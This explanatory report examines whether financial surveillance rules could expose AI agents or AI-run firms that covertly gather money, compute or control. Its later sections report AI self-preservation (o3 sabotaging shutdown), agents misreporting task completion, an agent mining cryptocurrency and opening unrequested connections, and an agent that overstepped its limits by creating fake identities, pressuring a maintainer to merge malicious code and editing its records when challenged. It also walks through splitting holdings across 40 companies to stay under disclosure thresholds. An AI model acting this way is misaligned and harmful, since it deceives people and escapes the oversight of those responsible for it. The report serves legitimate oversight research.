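# Could financial surveillance expose AI agents and AI-run firms that quietly amass money, compute or control?

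## What financial surveillance looks for and what an AI-run entity could hide

Financial surveillance is the set of rules through which governments learn who holds money, who moves it and who controls companies. Legislators wrote most of these rules with money launderers, tax evaders and secretive investors in mind. Banks, brokers and investors do much of the daily work of checking identities, adding up holdings and sending reports to state agencies.

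An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as payments or purchases, without a person approving each step. Its principal is the person or organisation that it acts for and that answers for it. An AI-run entity is a company, account or wallet for which agents make the day-to-day decisions, whoever owns it on paper. The worry is covert accumulation, which means building up money, control of companies or compute (the chips and cloud capacity that AI systems run on) while hiding how much there is or who directs it. Whether existing rules could expose this depends first on what they require people to reveal, and to whom.

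### Five kinds of rule

Stake disclosure applies to companies listed on a stock exchange. An investor whose holding passes a set percentage must announce it, so that the company and the market know somebody is gathering votes. In the United States the threshold is five percent of a class of voting shares. According to *Schedules 13D and 13G*, a US government guide for investors, a person or group that crosses it files a report with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. The company and the exchanges also receive the report, and anyone can look it up in EDGAR, the SEC's public database. The duty falls on the "beneficial owner", which in US securities law means whoever can vote or sell the shares, even indirectly or jointly with others. A cash-settled swap, which pays the gain or loss on a share without transferring the share or its vote, fits that definition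 poorly. But when the SEC changed its rules in 2023, it also explained how the holder of such a swap may in some circumstances count as a beneficial owner.

Banks must check who their customers are even without any reason to suspect them, and must keep these know-your-customer (KYC) checks up for as long as the customer stays. *Tracking Financial Crime Through Code and Law* (El Harras and Salahddine, 2025), a review of 33 studies of compliance technology, cites the international standard for these checks, Recommendation 10 of the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards. Under that recommendation, a financial firm verifies the client's identity, identifies the beneficial owners and makes sure it clearly understands the purpose and nature of the business. It must also screen the names against blacklists. The bank keeps this information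 on file, where the public can't see it and the state generally sees it only if it asks or the bank reports something. None of these duties is directly about who or what will operate the account afterwards, though a careful bank might well ask.

A company's owner can be hidden behind other companies or behind nominees, people or firms that appear as owner or director on someone else's behalf. Beneficial ownership rules try to identify the human who ultimately owns or controls the company, known in company and anti-money-laundering law as the beneficial owner. The company reports that person's name to a register, which may be open to the police, banks or the general public, depending on the country. The United States has largely given up collecting these names. On August 11, 2026, FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, issued a rule that permanently exempts US companies and US persons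 from reporting and leaves the duty only on foreign entities registered to do business in the country (Resnikoff, Barganz and colleagues, *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*). FinCEN will also delete what the newly exempt US persons had already filed, according to Steptoe's *FinCEN Issues Final Rule Eliminating Beneficial Ownership Reporting for US Companies*. For an ordinary US company, that leaves only the ownership information its bank gathered through its own checks.

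Unlike the rules above, which concern names and holdings, suspicious activity reporting concerns behaviour. A suspicious activity report (SAR), which many countries call a suspicious transaction report, is a confidential report from a financial firm to the state about a transaction the firm suspects. It usually begins with transaction monitoring, in which software scans payments for patterns that may warrant a report. El Harras and Salahddine describe the software as a filter that raises alerts, and compliance officers then decide whether each alert points to money laundering or terrorist financing. If they find no innocent explanation, the firm must notify the national financial intelligence unit, the agency that links financial firms with the authorities, without involving the customer.

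The other rules rely on aggregation, which means adding up the holdings or exposures of several parties and treating them as one. Without it, anyone could divide a large stake between two companies and have nothing to announce. Under US stake disclosure rules, investors must do this sum themselves. Two or more people who agree to act together in buying, holding, voting or selling a company's shares count as a group, and the rules apply to their combined stake. The online broker Interactive Brokers warns clients in its notice *SEC Sections 13(d) and 13(g) Filing Requirements* that its automatic alerts cover only accounts held there and don't account for the group rules. A client with shares elsewhere, or with partners, has to work out the rest. If a group doesn't file, the regulator has to find the total itself.

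### How an agent holds or moves money today

An AI agent is not a legal person and has no passport to show a bank. It can work inside a human's account, run a company's affairs, or use a cryptocurrency wallet that doesn't require a name.

Agents have very different powers inside people's accounts. Meta launched Muse, a personal assistant, in September 2026, and users can connect it to their finances through Plaid, a firm that links apps to bank accounts. *You don’t want rogue agents* (Hong, 2026) reported that Muse can then give guidance on balances, transactions and investments. The German bank Scalable Capital had gone further in August by letting customers place trades through ChatGPT, Claude or Grok. Customers had to approve the trades, and the assistants could not make payments or withdraw money.

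An agent that has the customer's password faces no such limits. The bank's systems treat it as the customer, so it has the same permissions and leaves no separate audit trail, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*. In October 2026 JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and the broker Charles Schwab said that they would not allow this kind of log-in. Schwab's chief executive said that unauthorised agents try to move client money 10 to 20 times a week, but that figure includes only the attempts that Schwab recognised. Wells Fargo chose to put the risk on the customer. Its new terms treat every transaction that an agent starts as authorised by the customer, and they disclaim any duty to monitor agents. JPMorgan's revised agreement, which takes effect in January 2027, likewise lets the bank rely on an agent's instructions as the customer's own.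 These clauses help decide who bears a loss, but they don't help anyone detect the agent, because the record still shows one human customer doing everything. One proposed remedy is "know your agent" checks, which Gordon (2026), in *Know your agent*, reported as the next compliance challenge for financial firms.

An agent can do more through a company, which can own shares, open several bank accounts and sign a contract for cloud computing. The agent needs only the permissions that an employee would have. Some providers now offer accounts designed for agents. In September 2026 Ant International, a payments company, introduced a business account that agents can use to move money under set permissions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026). The provider knows about the agent in that case, but may not when an agent uses an ordinary company account. A KYC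 check could confirm that the company and its owner are real without revealing that neither the owner nor any employee makes the decisions.

In a self-custody wallet, whoever holds the key controls the cryptocurrency, with no bank or exchange in between. The US exchange Coinbase launched Agentic Wallets in February 2026. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, quoted Coinbase's announcement that agents could "manage funds, hold identity, and transact onchain without human intervention". Users can cap an agent's spending per session and per transaction, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents*.

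In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, Marino and Juels (2025) examine what changes when an agent holds a wallet. One of their examples is Terminal of Truths, an agent that promoted a joke cryptocurrency held in its wallet. The token's value rose to over $1 million. Ordinary money, they point out, generally has to sit in a bank or similar institution, which handles so much activity that it can observe and block what passes through it. Some people propose using this power to keep AI agents in check. A blockchain, the shared ledger on which cryptocurrency moves, has no such middleman to stop a payment or freeze an account. The ledger publicly shows every amount and address but no names, and Marino and Juels add that an observer may not be able to tell an agent's payments from a human's.

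Marino and Juels wrote a position paper, and much of the harm they describe is hypothetical. They also acknowledge that some controls remain. Exchanges and other firms that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money can demand identification, as can firms that hold customers' keys. Issuers of stablecoins, tokens whose value tracks a currency such as the dollar, can freeze funds. But Marino and Juels think a determined user, or an agent that has learned to avoid these controls, can often get round them.

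### Who stands behind the agent

The same strange payment can have three quite different explanations, and the rules above do not cope equally well with them.

In one case, a human principal knowingly hides behind AI agents, which could keep up more companies and accounts than one person could manage alone. This is the closest case to the evasion the rules were designed to catch, so experience with human evaders should carry over fairly well. Criminals already appear to use agents as a workforce. Hong cites a research note from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, on a campaign in which three open-source agents allegedly broke into at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 credit card records from two of them. That campaign involved theft rather than quietly building a fortune through companies. Someone other than the principal can also take control of an agent. Marino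 and Juels mention AIxbt, an agent that sent about $100,000 of cryptocurrency to an attacker who had slipped it a command.

In another case, an agent exceeds the instructions of an honest principal, who may not know. National Law Review lists "mandate violations" among the banks' concerns, meaning agents that overspend, change the recipient of a payment or otherwise go beyond what the customer agreed to. Some of these violations are simple errors. In another of Marino and Juels's examples, an agent named Lobstar Wilde tried to tip somebody $100 in cryptocurrency and sent tokens worth $450,000. Covert accumulation would look different. For example, an agent told to grow a portfolio might do so by means that its principal never approved and that it does not report. In such cases the customer would want to hear from the bank and so could, at least in theory, help the authorities.

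The remaining case is an agent with no principal, whose owner might have died or abandoned it, or which might have escaped from whoever ran it. Marino and Juels warn that if an agent works under a pseudonym, or runs across a decentralised network, there may be no way to identify it or switch it off. Developers can already deploy agents on Oasis, a blockchain network that runs them inside protected hardware. Even these agents start out with a human behind them, the developer who deployed them, and none of the incidents described here clearly involves an agent without one. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) noted that agents cannot bear legal responsibility under existing US law, and a disclosure duty would be hard to enforce with nobody to fine for ignoring it. A bank could still close the account, and a stablecoin issuer could still freeze the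 tokens, without identifying who is behind the agent.

These cases are hard to tell apart from outside. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* relays reports by the news site Axios that agents had been operating in customers' accounts at US banks. In many instances the customers had handed over their log-in details, and some of the agents appeared to go beyond their instructions. Morgan Stanley told Axios that it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. In November 2026 Arizona's attorney general announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other companies over what she called the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents", according to NDTV's *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents*. She named no banks, and the investigation may never lead to charges. We can't tell from these reports whether the agents departed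 from their instructions or were directed by people who preferred to blame the software.

Officials mostly focus on agents whose principals they can identify. PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026) identified two concerns in officials' remarks on November 16: how financial institutions stay accountable for the agents they deploy, and how they can tell whether a customer's agent has authority to move money. Both concerns apply only when the institution or customer is known.

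### An invented example: 40 companies

The following example is pure invention. It describes no real case, and its round numbers are there to make the arithmetic easy.

In a hypothetical case, one AI operator, a single system of agents working to one plan, directs 40 companies that have 40 different owners on paper. Each company owns 0.2% of the same listed firm and holds cash-settled swaps over another 0.3% of its shares. Each also has five bank accounts, each moving $20,000 a day, and rents 25 advanced AI chips.

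| | Each company | All 40 together |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in the listed firm | 0.2% | 8% |
| Cash-settled swaps on the same firm | 0.3% | 12% |
| Bank accounts | 5 | 200 |
| Money moved per day | $100,000 | $4 million |
| Advanced AI chips | 25 | 1,000 |

The example doesn't specify who, if anyone, is behind the operator. A person may be using it as cover, or a client may have asked for a modest portfolio and know about only three of the companies. The example also doesn't specify whether the 40 owners are nominees or invented people.

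Each company looks unremarkable on its own because it holds only a twenty-fifth of the shares that would trigger disclosure in the United States, but the 40 together hold 1.6 times that threshold. Although the swaps carry no votes, the operator gains or loses money as if it owned 20% of the firm. The $4 million a day is a flow, and the same dollars might pass through several of the accounts, so it doesn't show how much money the operator has. None of the five kinds of rule requires anyone to count the chips, which would show up in the financial record only as payments to cloud providers.

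## Four views on whether these regimes would work

The main arguments about AI agents and financial controls come from a Bank of England employee, three scholars of law and philosophy, two groups of computer scientists and a libertarian think tank. None of them wrote about a case quite like the 40 companies, so each argument needs some adapting, which works better for some than for others.

### Money as a chokepoint

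Peter Denton, who works on payments operations at the Bank of England, thinks control over money could fill a gap left by controls on chips. He makes the case in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank's staff blog, where authors give their own views and not the Bank's. Many proposals for reducing the risks of AI focus on the chips that companies need to train large models. Denton explains that chips suit this purpose because authorities can detect, count and withhold them, and because few firms supply them. But chip controls do little to constrain a model once someone has trained and deployed it.

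A trained model can become much more capable when people connect it to tools such as a web browser, one form of what the AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner calls "unhobbling". Denton treats access to money as another such tool, and possibly a crucial one. An agent with money can hire people, buy computing power to copy itself, or pay for advertising that changes what the public thinks of AI. Because an agent may run on several cloud services in several countries, there may be no single machine to switch off, but a bank or card network can still refuse its payments. Denton also says that governments can scale the controls back if agents turn out to be less dangerous than people feared.

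He borrows his reason for thinking this would work from political science. Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* that many worldwide networks grow unevenly, around a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). Their financial example is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international transfers. According to Lawfare, a website about law and national security, the United States used intelligence from SWIFT after the September 11 attacks in 2001 to target organisations funding terrorist groups, and in 2012 the United States and Europe pressed SWIFT into cutting off Iranian banks.

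Everybody knew those banks' names and countries, so nobody had to identify them before disconnecting them. A hub that handled payments for the 40 companies would see 40 customers with nothing obvious in common, so its power to block them would be of little use until someone had linked them to each other.

Denton suggests five tools, which together would create a separate tier of the financial system for agents and leave people's own finances alone. Wallets that agents control would have to be registered. Tighter management of APIs, the interfaces that connect one piece of software to another, would govern how agents reach financial services. Regulators could cap how much an agent's wallet spends or limit what it may buy. Firms would flag unusual payments by agents and escalate them for review. Authorities would have prearranged powers to refuse agents service in high-risk situations. He leaves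 open who should be in charge. A central bank might hold the emergency powers where financial stability is at risk and consumer regulators might run the register, or a new authority could do all of it.

All five tools work best when somebody already knows that an agent is involved. They would suit the case Denton describes, in which a Washington Post journalist's OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking him. A cap would have limited the damage, but it applies to one wallet at a time. Even if every bank account in the 40-company example had a limit of $20,000 a day, the operator could keep moving its $4 million.

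Denton accepts that agents could hold cryptocurrency and pay for things under pseudonyms. But he argues that most economic activity that matters, such as hiring and procurement, still runs through the regulated system, so the places where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money remain chokepoints. He also expects hubs such as exchanges and stablecoin issuers to form even in networks designed to have none. He qualifies this with "at least at present" and says that regulators might need new methods if cryptocurrency stays decentralised. He argues that existing anti-money-laundering rules only have to be centralised enough to make unwanted behaviour difficult, not to catch every agent.

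### Identifying the agent as well as the customer

Knowing the customer may not help much when an agent has acted on its own. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with a story set in 2030, in which a homeowner lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and brings in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives because the house has been using other people's networks, including a defence contractor's. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can establish which one made the decision or on whose behalf.

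Arbel and colleagues call a link between an agent's action and a human principal "thin" identity, and they compare it to KYC checks in banking. It is close to what *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a framework of the kind Denton draws on, calls identity binding, which means authenticating a person or organisation and then linking them to an agent or its actions, without necessarily making the name public. "Thick" identity tells agents apart, which requires sorting copies and helpers into units that each pursue a stable and coherent set of goals.

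They think the law needs thin identity but that it would solve only a small share of the problems. A principal may be dead, abroad, penniless or impossible to find. Even an honest and solvent principal often can't foresee what an agent will do, and checking its every step would cost more than the agent is worth. They compare relying on principals alone to a legal system that could punish Walmart for a murder committed by an employee but couldn't punish the employee. Walmart may have had no way of knowing, whereas the employee could have chosen not to commit the crime. They think an agent is in a similar position to the employee, because its goals emerge from training, instructions and circumstances that no human fully controls. They therefore think the law should be able to take an agent's money or withdraw its permissions. This requires agents to change course when a penalty would get in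 the way of their goals, but not to be conscious.

Penalties have to fall on the right agent, which Arbel and colleagues illustrate with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whichever twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If both are happy as long as either one succeeds, Anna will confess to everything and give Betty her assets before anyone can seize them. The 40 companies would behave like the second pair of twins. If a regulator fined one, the operator could abandon that company and continue through the other 39. Perfect customer checks would give the regulator 40 correct names without revealing that one operator was behind them all.

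Arbel and colleagues admit that nobody can yet identify agents in the thick sense. Copies of one model may share a goal or compete, and models from different companies may work as a single unit. Some agents exist for one short task, while others last for years and change gradually until little of the original remains. A copy may inherit all of its predecessor's memory or only part. Engineers can't read an agent's goals from the model's internals, so they have to infer them from behaviour, which can mislead. People who fear liability will also prefer agents that nobody can trace to them. Arbel and colleagues say that starting another copy is "millions of times easier" than stealing a human identity or setting up a company. That number is a figure of speech, and a new copy would still need a bank account.

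Arbel and colleagues do cite an experiment on whether a model treats its copies as itself. Palisade Research, a group that studies risky AI behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When researchers told models that this was their only copy and would never run again, the ones that already resisted did so more often. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that some models' concern for themselves extends to their copies. But o3 resisted less when the instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" rather than the model. If behaviour depends this much on wording, it is hard to be confident that a model has stable goals for the law to identify. Arbel and colleagues hope to get round the problem with a new type of company for AIs to run, which would give the AIs reasons to organise themselves into identifiable units.

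### Agents that never need a bank

Denton's chokepoints matter only if an agent has to pass through them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a multi-university research group, explains why it might not. In 2013 FinCEN classed those who exchange or administer cryptocurrency as money transmitters, but not those who merely use it. US regulation has therefore applied mostly at the points where cryptocurrency is converted into ordinary money. An agent that used self-custody wallets and paid other agents directly could avoid those points altogether.

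In 2019, FinCEN extended its reach to mixers, services that obscure where cryptocurrency came from. That change underlies the US prosecution over the mixer Tornado Cash, in which the government argues that somebody was running a business. Allen and colleagues ask who the operator would be if an agent funded and ran the service. They describe a possible "unstoppable autonomous agent" that nobody can shut down, either because someone built it that way or because it began as an ordinary agent that escaped and copied itself. An operator's bad reputation would not protect anyone, because it would come only after the harm, and a pseudonymous operator could avoid it.

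The same survey gives good reasons not to overstate this danger. In tests, models have copied themselves on a single machine but have not managed the whole process on outside infrastructure. Identity verification was a particular difficulty, which suggests that ordinary customer checks already get in the way. Most agent payment systems run on stablecoins, and the two big issuers, Circle and Tether, freeze tokens in response to sanctions requests. Allen and colleagues also reject the popular claim that a wallet makes an agent independent, because a wallet lets the agent pay without asking but the operator can still turn off the server.

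*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent could become independent in stages. It defines a self-sovereign agent as one that keeps itself running by obtaining and spending resources, with no continuing human involvement.

| Level | What the agent can do | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks using a sponsor's accounts and money | The sponsor ends the process or withdraws its log-in |
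| 2. Self-funded | Hold money and earn enough to cover its costs | The host closes the machine or account that it depends on |
| 3. Replicating | Pay for new hosting and start copies that continue its work | Hosts remove copies faster than new ones appear |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Also revise its own methods and code as conditions change | Possibly nothing that a single provider or authority can do |

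An agent reaches the second level when it breaks even over some period, such as a week:

E[R] ≥ C_op = C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is its expected revenue, and C_op is its total operating cost, which covers running the model (C_inf), outside tools (C_tool), rented computers and storage (C_cloud), transaction fees (C_tx) and work wasted on failures and retries (C_retry).

Qu and colleagues report that one person said his agent earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. They also report MiniMax's claim that its M2.5 model can run for about a dollar an hour, or $168 for a week without breaks, which would leave $32 for everything else. These figures describe different systems and come from people with something to promote, so they show only that a very cheap agent in a narrow line of work could conceivably break even. Such an agent could survive,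 but it wouldn't accumulate anything. Buying 8% of a listed company takes a large surplus or a wealthy principal, and a wealthy principal doesn't need the agent to cover its costs.

Qu and colleagues concede that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet, partly for economic reasons. A strong agent succeeded at only 2.5% of the real freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. That 2025 result is probably already out of date, since Allen and colleagues cite measurements by METR, an AI evaluation group, in which the length of task that agents can complete doubled about every seven months. Other obstacles are harder to measure. Small errors build up over long jobs, and an agent that rewrites its own methods can break things that used to work.

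Qu and colleagues argue that cloud providers and governments could not keep such agents out entirely, because central control "affects prevalence, not existence". An agent could spread itself across providers and countries, and some developers would release one as an experiment whatever the law said. Even a few might matter, they say, as early botnets did. This is a good reason to doubt that financial controls would stop every such agent, but Denton does not claim they would. A regime that kept these agents rare and poor would achieve most of what he wants.

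### Mandates built on weak premises

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, has criticized proposals to make AI companies run KYC checks on their customers. It starts from the premise that Americans are generally free to do business with each other and decide between themselves what records to keep. It argues that anyone who wants to override this must defend further premises, which it doesn't think hold up. The proposals cover AI companies rather than banks, which already have such duties. But much of Cato's evidence comes from the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law on bank reporting, so its criticism also applies to the kind of surveillance that might expose an AI-run firm.

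A mandate assumes that some classes of transaction carry a heightened risk of crime. Cato imagines an AI laboratory that has to monitor customers who do cybersecurity work. Much of that work is routine, and it is hard to say where the risky part begins. Nervous officials would probably include too much, and firms might then leave the field, so fewer people would work on defences. A mandate also assumes that milder measures would not be enough. Cato lists tougher penalties, better-funded enforcement and stronger cybersecurity, and says that nobody has tested these properly.

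Supporters must also believe that knowing more about customers leads to timely enforcement. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, banks report every cash transaction above $10,000, with names and identity numbers, even when they have known the customer for decades. Congress has tried to cut this paperwork since 1994 without success. Cato cites an estimate of $59 billion in compliance costs in a single year, compared with 275 investigations by the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency. An AI company that faced penalties for missing a risky customer would have a strong incentive to report every doubtful one.

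Cato's most effective attack is on the premise that detection can be precise. Somebody testing a rural hospital's defences and a member of a ransomware gang may type the same request into an AI model. If the company asks for their purposes, the honest customer will tell the truth and the criminal will lie. Cato says such checks "will filter for candor, more so than criminality". Some bank customers already split cash deposits to stay under the reporting threshold, and Congress had to make that a crime too. Customers of AI companies could split up their work more easily, by using several accounts and providers or by running downloadable models on their own machines.

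Cato also questions the assumption that nobody will collect too much data or misuse it. Logs of security work would show where thousands of firms are vulnerable, so a breach would give attackers a list of targets. Journalists and researchers might stop asking questions if they thought the government could read them. Cato doubts that detection would lead to enforcement, since many offenders live in countries where a US subpoena has little force. It also doubts that enforcement would necessarily serve the public, because agencies short of staff might avoid the hard cases and go after start-ups, which would protect the largest AI companies from competition. Cato does accept KYC in a narrow setting, where a laboratory gives a few partners early access to its most capable systems.

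Some of Cato's argument applies poorly to covert accumulation. A rule about holding five percent of a company's votes sets a clear threshold, so applying it doesn't take the judgement needed to decide whether someone's security research is suspicious. Tougher penalties, Cato's first alternative, also work only if there is somebody to punish. But Cato's point about candour is a serious problem for Denton's register of wallets, because the owners who signed up would mostly be those with nothing to hide.

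### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about whether agents gather money and computing power without anyone telling them to. Arbel and colleagues expect agents to pursue goals that nobody gave them. Qu and colleagues analyse agents that pursue objectives set by their developers, such as earning revenue. If all agents are of the second kind, a human chose each one's objective.

Denton's tools and thin identity both depend on identity checks. Agents struggled with verification in the tests that Allen and colleagues cite, but Cato expects determined people to get through eventually. Once a company has passed its checks, a register may name the person who controls it or only a nominee. Stake disclosure rules set a clearer threshold, but their usefulness depends on whether investors can use cash-settled swaps to stay below it.

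None of this would expose the 40 companies unless somebody recognised them as one actor, and they have no ownership links to follow. Even then, a suspicious activity report would have to lead to action before the money was moved elsewhere. Denton relies on existing monitoring to add enough friction, while Cato thinks most of that monitoring only produces paperwork. Sanctions are a practical test of this dispute because governments have used financial chokepoints for years against people who spread control across many companies.

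A duty to disclose that AI runs an account or a firm would help most if dishonest owners had some reason to obey it. Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns in automated purchases of rented computing power, but a buyer might avoid notice by spreading orders over several providers. Denton wants to leave people's own finances alone, but somebody might first have to check everyone's accounts to tell the agents from the people.

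## Whether AI agents can and do gather resources unasked

An agent that secretly built up wealth would need to be able to get money and computing power, and would have to do so without instructions. Researchers have mostly measured that ability in controlled tests. Their knowledge of unprompted behaviour comes from a few incidents, nearly all on machines that somebody was already monitoring.

### What agents manage in tests

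The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, has run the most relevant tests. Its *RepliBench*, published in spring 2025, measures whether an agent could copy itself across the internet and keep the copies running. This takes many of the same skills as quietly amassing money, though the aim is different. AISI identified four abilities that a successful escape would require, then wrote 20 groups of tasks to test them.

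| Ability | Example of a task | Results in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Copy a set of weights from a protected server | Poor against the more realistic defences |
| Obtaining money and compute | Open an account with a cloud provider | Strong on websites with clear steps, patchy at raising money |
| Replicating onto new machines | Start a copy that can then start its own copy | Weak |
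| Persisting there | Set up a system for directing many machines | Weak |

AISI ran the tests in an isolated environment and, where it could, used simulated versions of payment processors and cloud providers. Models were good at navigating cloud providers' websites, renting machines of a suitable size and sending cryptocurrency. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money, but none passed the simulated identity check.

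The best of the seven models scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, or on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. These scores are less impressive than they sound, because they give the chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If a model succeeds with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, that chance is

1 − (1 − p)^10

which passes 50% once p reaches about 7%. A model could get this score on a task that it fails 93 times in 100. That may be good enough for an agent that can keep trying for free, but a payment firm might well notice the failures that come before the success.

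Other problems push the scores in the opposite direction. Some models gave up early or claimed to have finished tasks they had never started. Others identified the environment as simulated and refused to continue, or skipped steps that seemed unethical. A model with the same skills but fewer ethical limits might have scored higher.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, tracks 11 of the 20 groups of tasks and shows that scores rose quickly. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were still best at obtaining money and compute and still struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep access to them. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an agent must complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. As a rough illustration,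 an agent with a 60% chance at each of four independent steps would complete all four only about 13% of the time (0.6^4). It could retry, but each retry would give someone another chance to notice.

AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model could replicate itself or would try to do so spontaneously. The tests also leave out much of what covert accumulation involves. An agent that can rent one machine in a simulation may not be able to look after a large sum for a year, invest it sensibly and keep its size secret.

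As of late October 2026, AISI had not announced newer RepliBench scores on its blog, and the 2025 results probably understate what current models can do. In 2026 AISI reported that the length of cybersecurity tasks models can complete on their own was doubling every few months, and that the doubling had sped up. Hacking and handling money are different skills, but both depend on following a long plan.

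### Spending money and earning it

AISI learned much more about how agents spend money than about how they earn it. The main test of earning that AISI described had agents beg from simulated people, which is a poor guide to whether an agent could find customers or run a profitable business.

Qu and colleagues mention users who set OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to trading and freelance jobs. They also cite a demonstration by the AI company Anthropic in which agents, with little human guidance, wrote a 100,000-line C compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. Somebody might pay for work like that, but the agents didn't have to find a buyer, agree a price or collect the money. The agent that writes blog posts reportedly earned $200 in a week, but that is one person's account of a single week.

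Agents in cryptocurrency have handled larger sums, without showing much business sense. Terminal of Truths made its token valuable, but people had given it the wallet and the token, and a holder who tried to sell everything at once might get far less than the market price. It also became famous by posting in public, so it was not covert. AIxbt lost money to an attacker, and Lobstar Wilde sent far too large a tip. An agent that loses money this easily would struggle to keep a secret fortune.

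All these agents had an operator who supplied the computing power and tools and wanted them to make money, or at least use it, so their behavior is weak evidence of whether an agent would gather resources unasked.

### The mining episode at Alibaba

An AI agent might gather resources unasked because its developer specified a goal badly and the agent found a harmful shortcut to it. Marino and Juels think cryptocurrency could become a common shortcut, because money helps with almost any purpose. An agent may also seek money as a useful step towards an unrelated goal. This idea, called instrumental convergence, has a long history in AI safety, but it doesn't predict how strong the tendency will be.

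The case that people most often cite comes from *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba on ROME, an agent for programming and similar work. The team trained ROME with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to how well it scores on tasks. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some alerts were for attempts to reach the company's internal network, and others were for traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn coins by doing calculations for a blockchain.

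The developers first suspected a wrong setting or an intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular times over several runs. They compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started those actions itself. In one instance it opened a connection that could have let an outside computer in past the firewall. It also diverted graphics chips from training to mining. The developers say that neither action was requested in a prompt or needed for the tasks.

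The developers' account is more limited than Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), which made this sound like an agent turning to crime. They don't report how much was mined or who would have received the coins, so it isn't clear that the agent acquired anything it could later spend. Marino and Juels say that the agent opened the hidden connections "in order to mine crypto", but the developers list the connection and the mining as separate events and don't say that one served the other. The developers describe the incident in a part of their report about preparing training data, so there is some doubt about whether ROME or another model was responsible.

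According to a later post on X, presented as Alibaba's follow-up, the model had been asked to investigate abnormal processor use on a server, and it simulated a mining program to create something suspicious to investigate. The post said that this happened in an isolated environment with no outside effect, which is hard to reconcile with the original report of traffic to an external address. If the post is right, the mining was only simulated and the agent gathered no resources.

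Even in the more alarming version, a bank would have seen nothing, because the agent would have been mining cryptocurrency on the developers' own chips, without a customer, a payment or an account in anyone's name. The first financial trace would have been a larger computing bill or a sale of the coins.

### Invented people in a security test

AISI's own agents provided stronger evidence that an agent may hide what it is doing. The episode took place in late July 2026 and is described in AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published that August. AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to test hacking skills. It ran seven models through a security challenge 122 times in total, with open internet access and with the developers' misuse filters switched off.

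In 10 of those runs, agents took actions against real people and organisations without AISI's approval. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 in 9 of its 43 runs and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 runs. These rates are a poor basis for predicting how often agents would do this elsewhere, because they come from a single task and one Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions in one long effort.

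That agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

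An agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the accounts and used them. Because one agent had several names and several agents shared an account, counting accounts would have given the wrong number of actors. The 40 companies present the same difficulty.

The agent wasn't after money, and AISI concluded that it was trying to complete its assigned task. An error in some prompts made the task harder than AISI intended by implying that it couldn't be solved within the rules, but agents also overstepped in some runs where the prompt was correct. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because AISI hadn't thought it necessary. AISI can't say when, or to what extent, the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

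AISI discovered all this on the morning of July 28, when its security monitoring picked up data leaving a test system through a network that disguises where traffic comes from. It stopped the runs within an hour. The behaviour had begun on July 25, so it went unnoticed for up to three days on AISI's own machines, even though AISI's job is to look for such behaviour. A fake identity on a code-sharing site is also much easier to create than one that a bank will accept as a customer.

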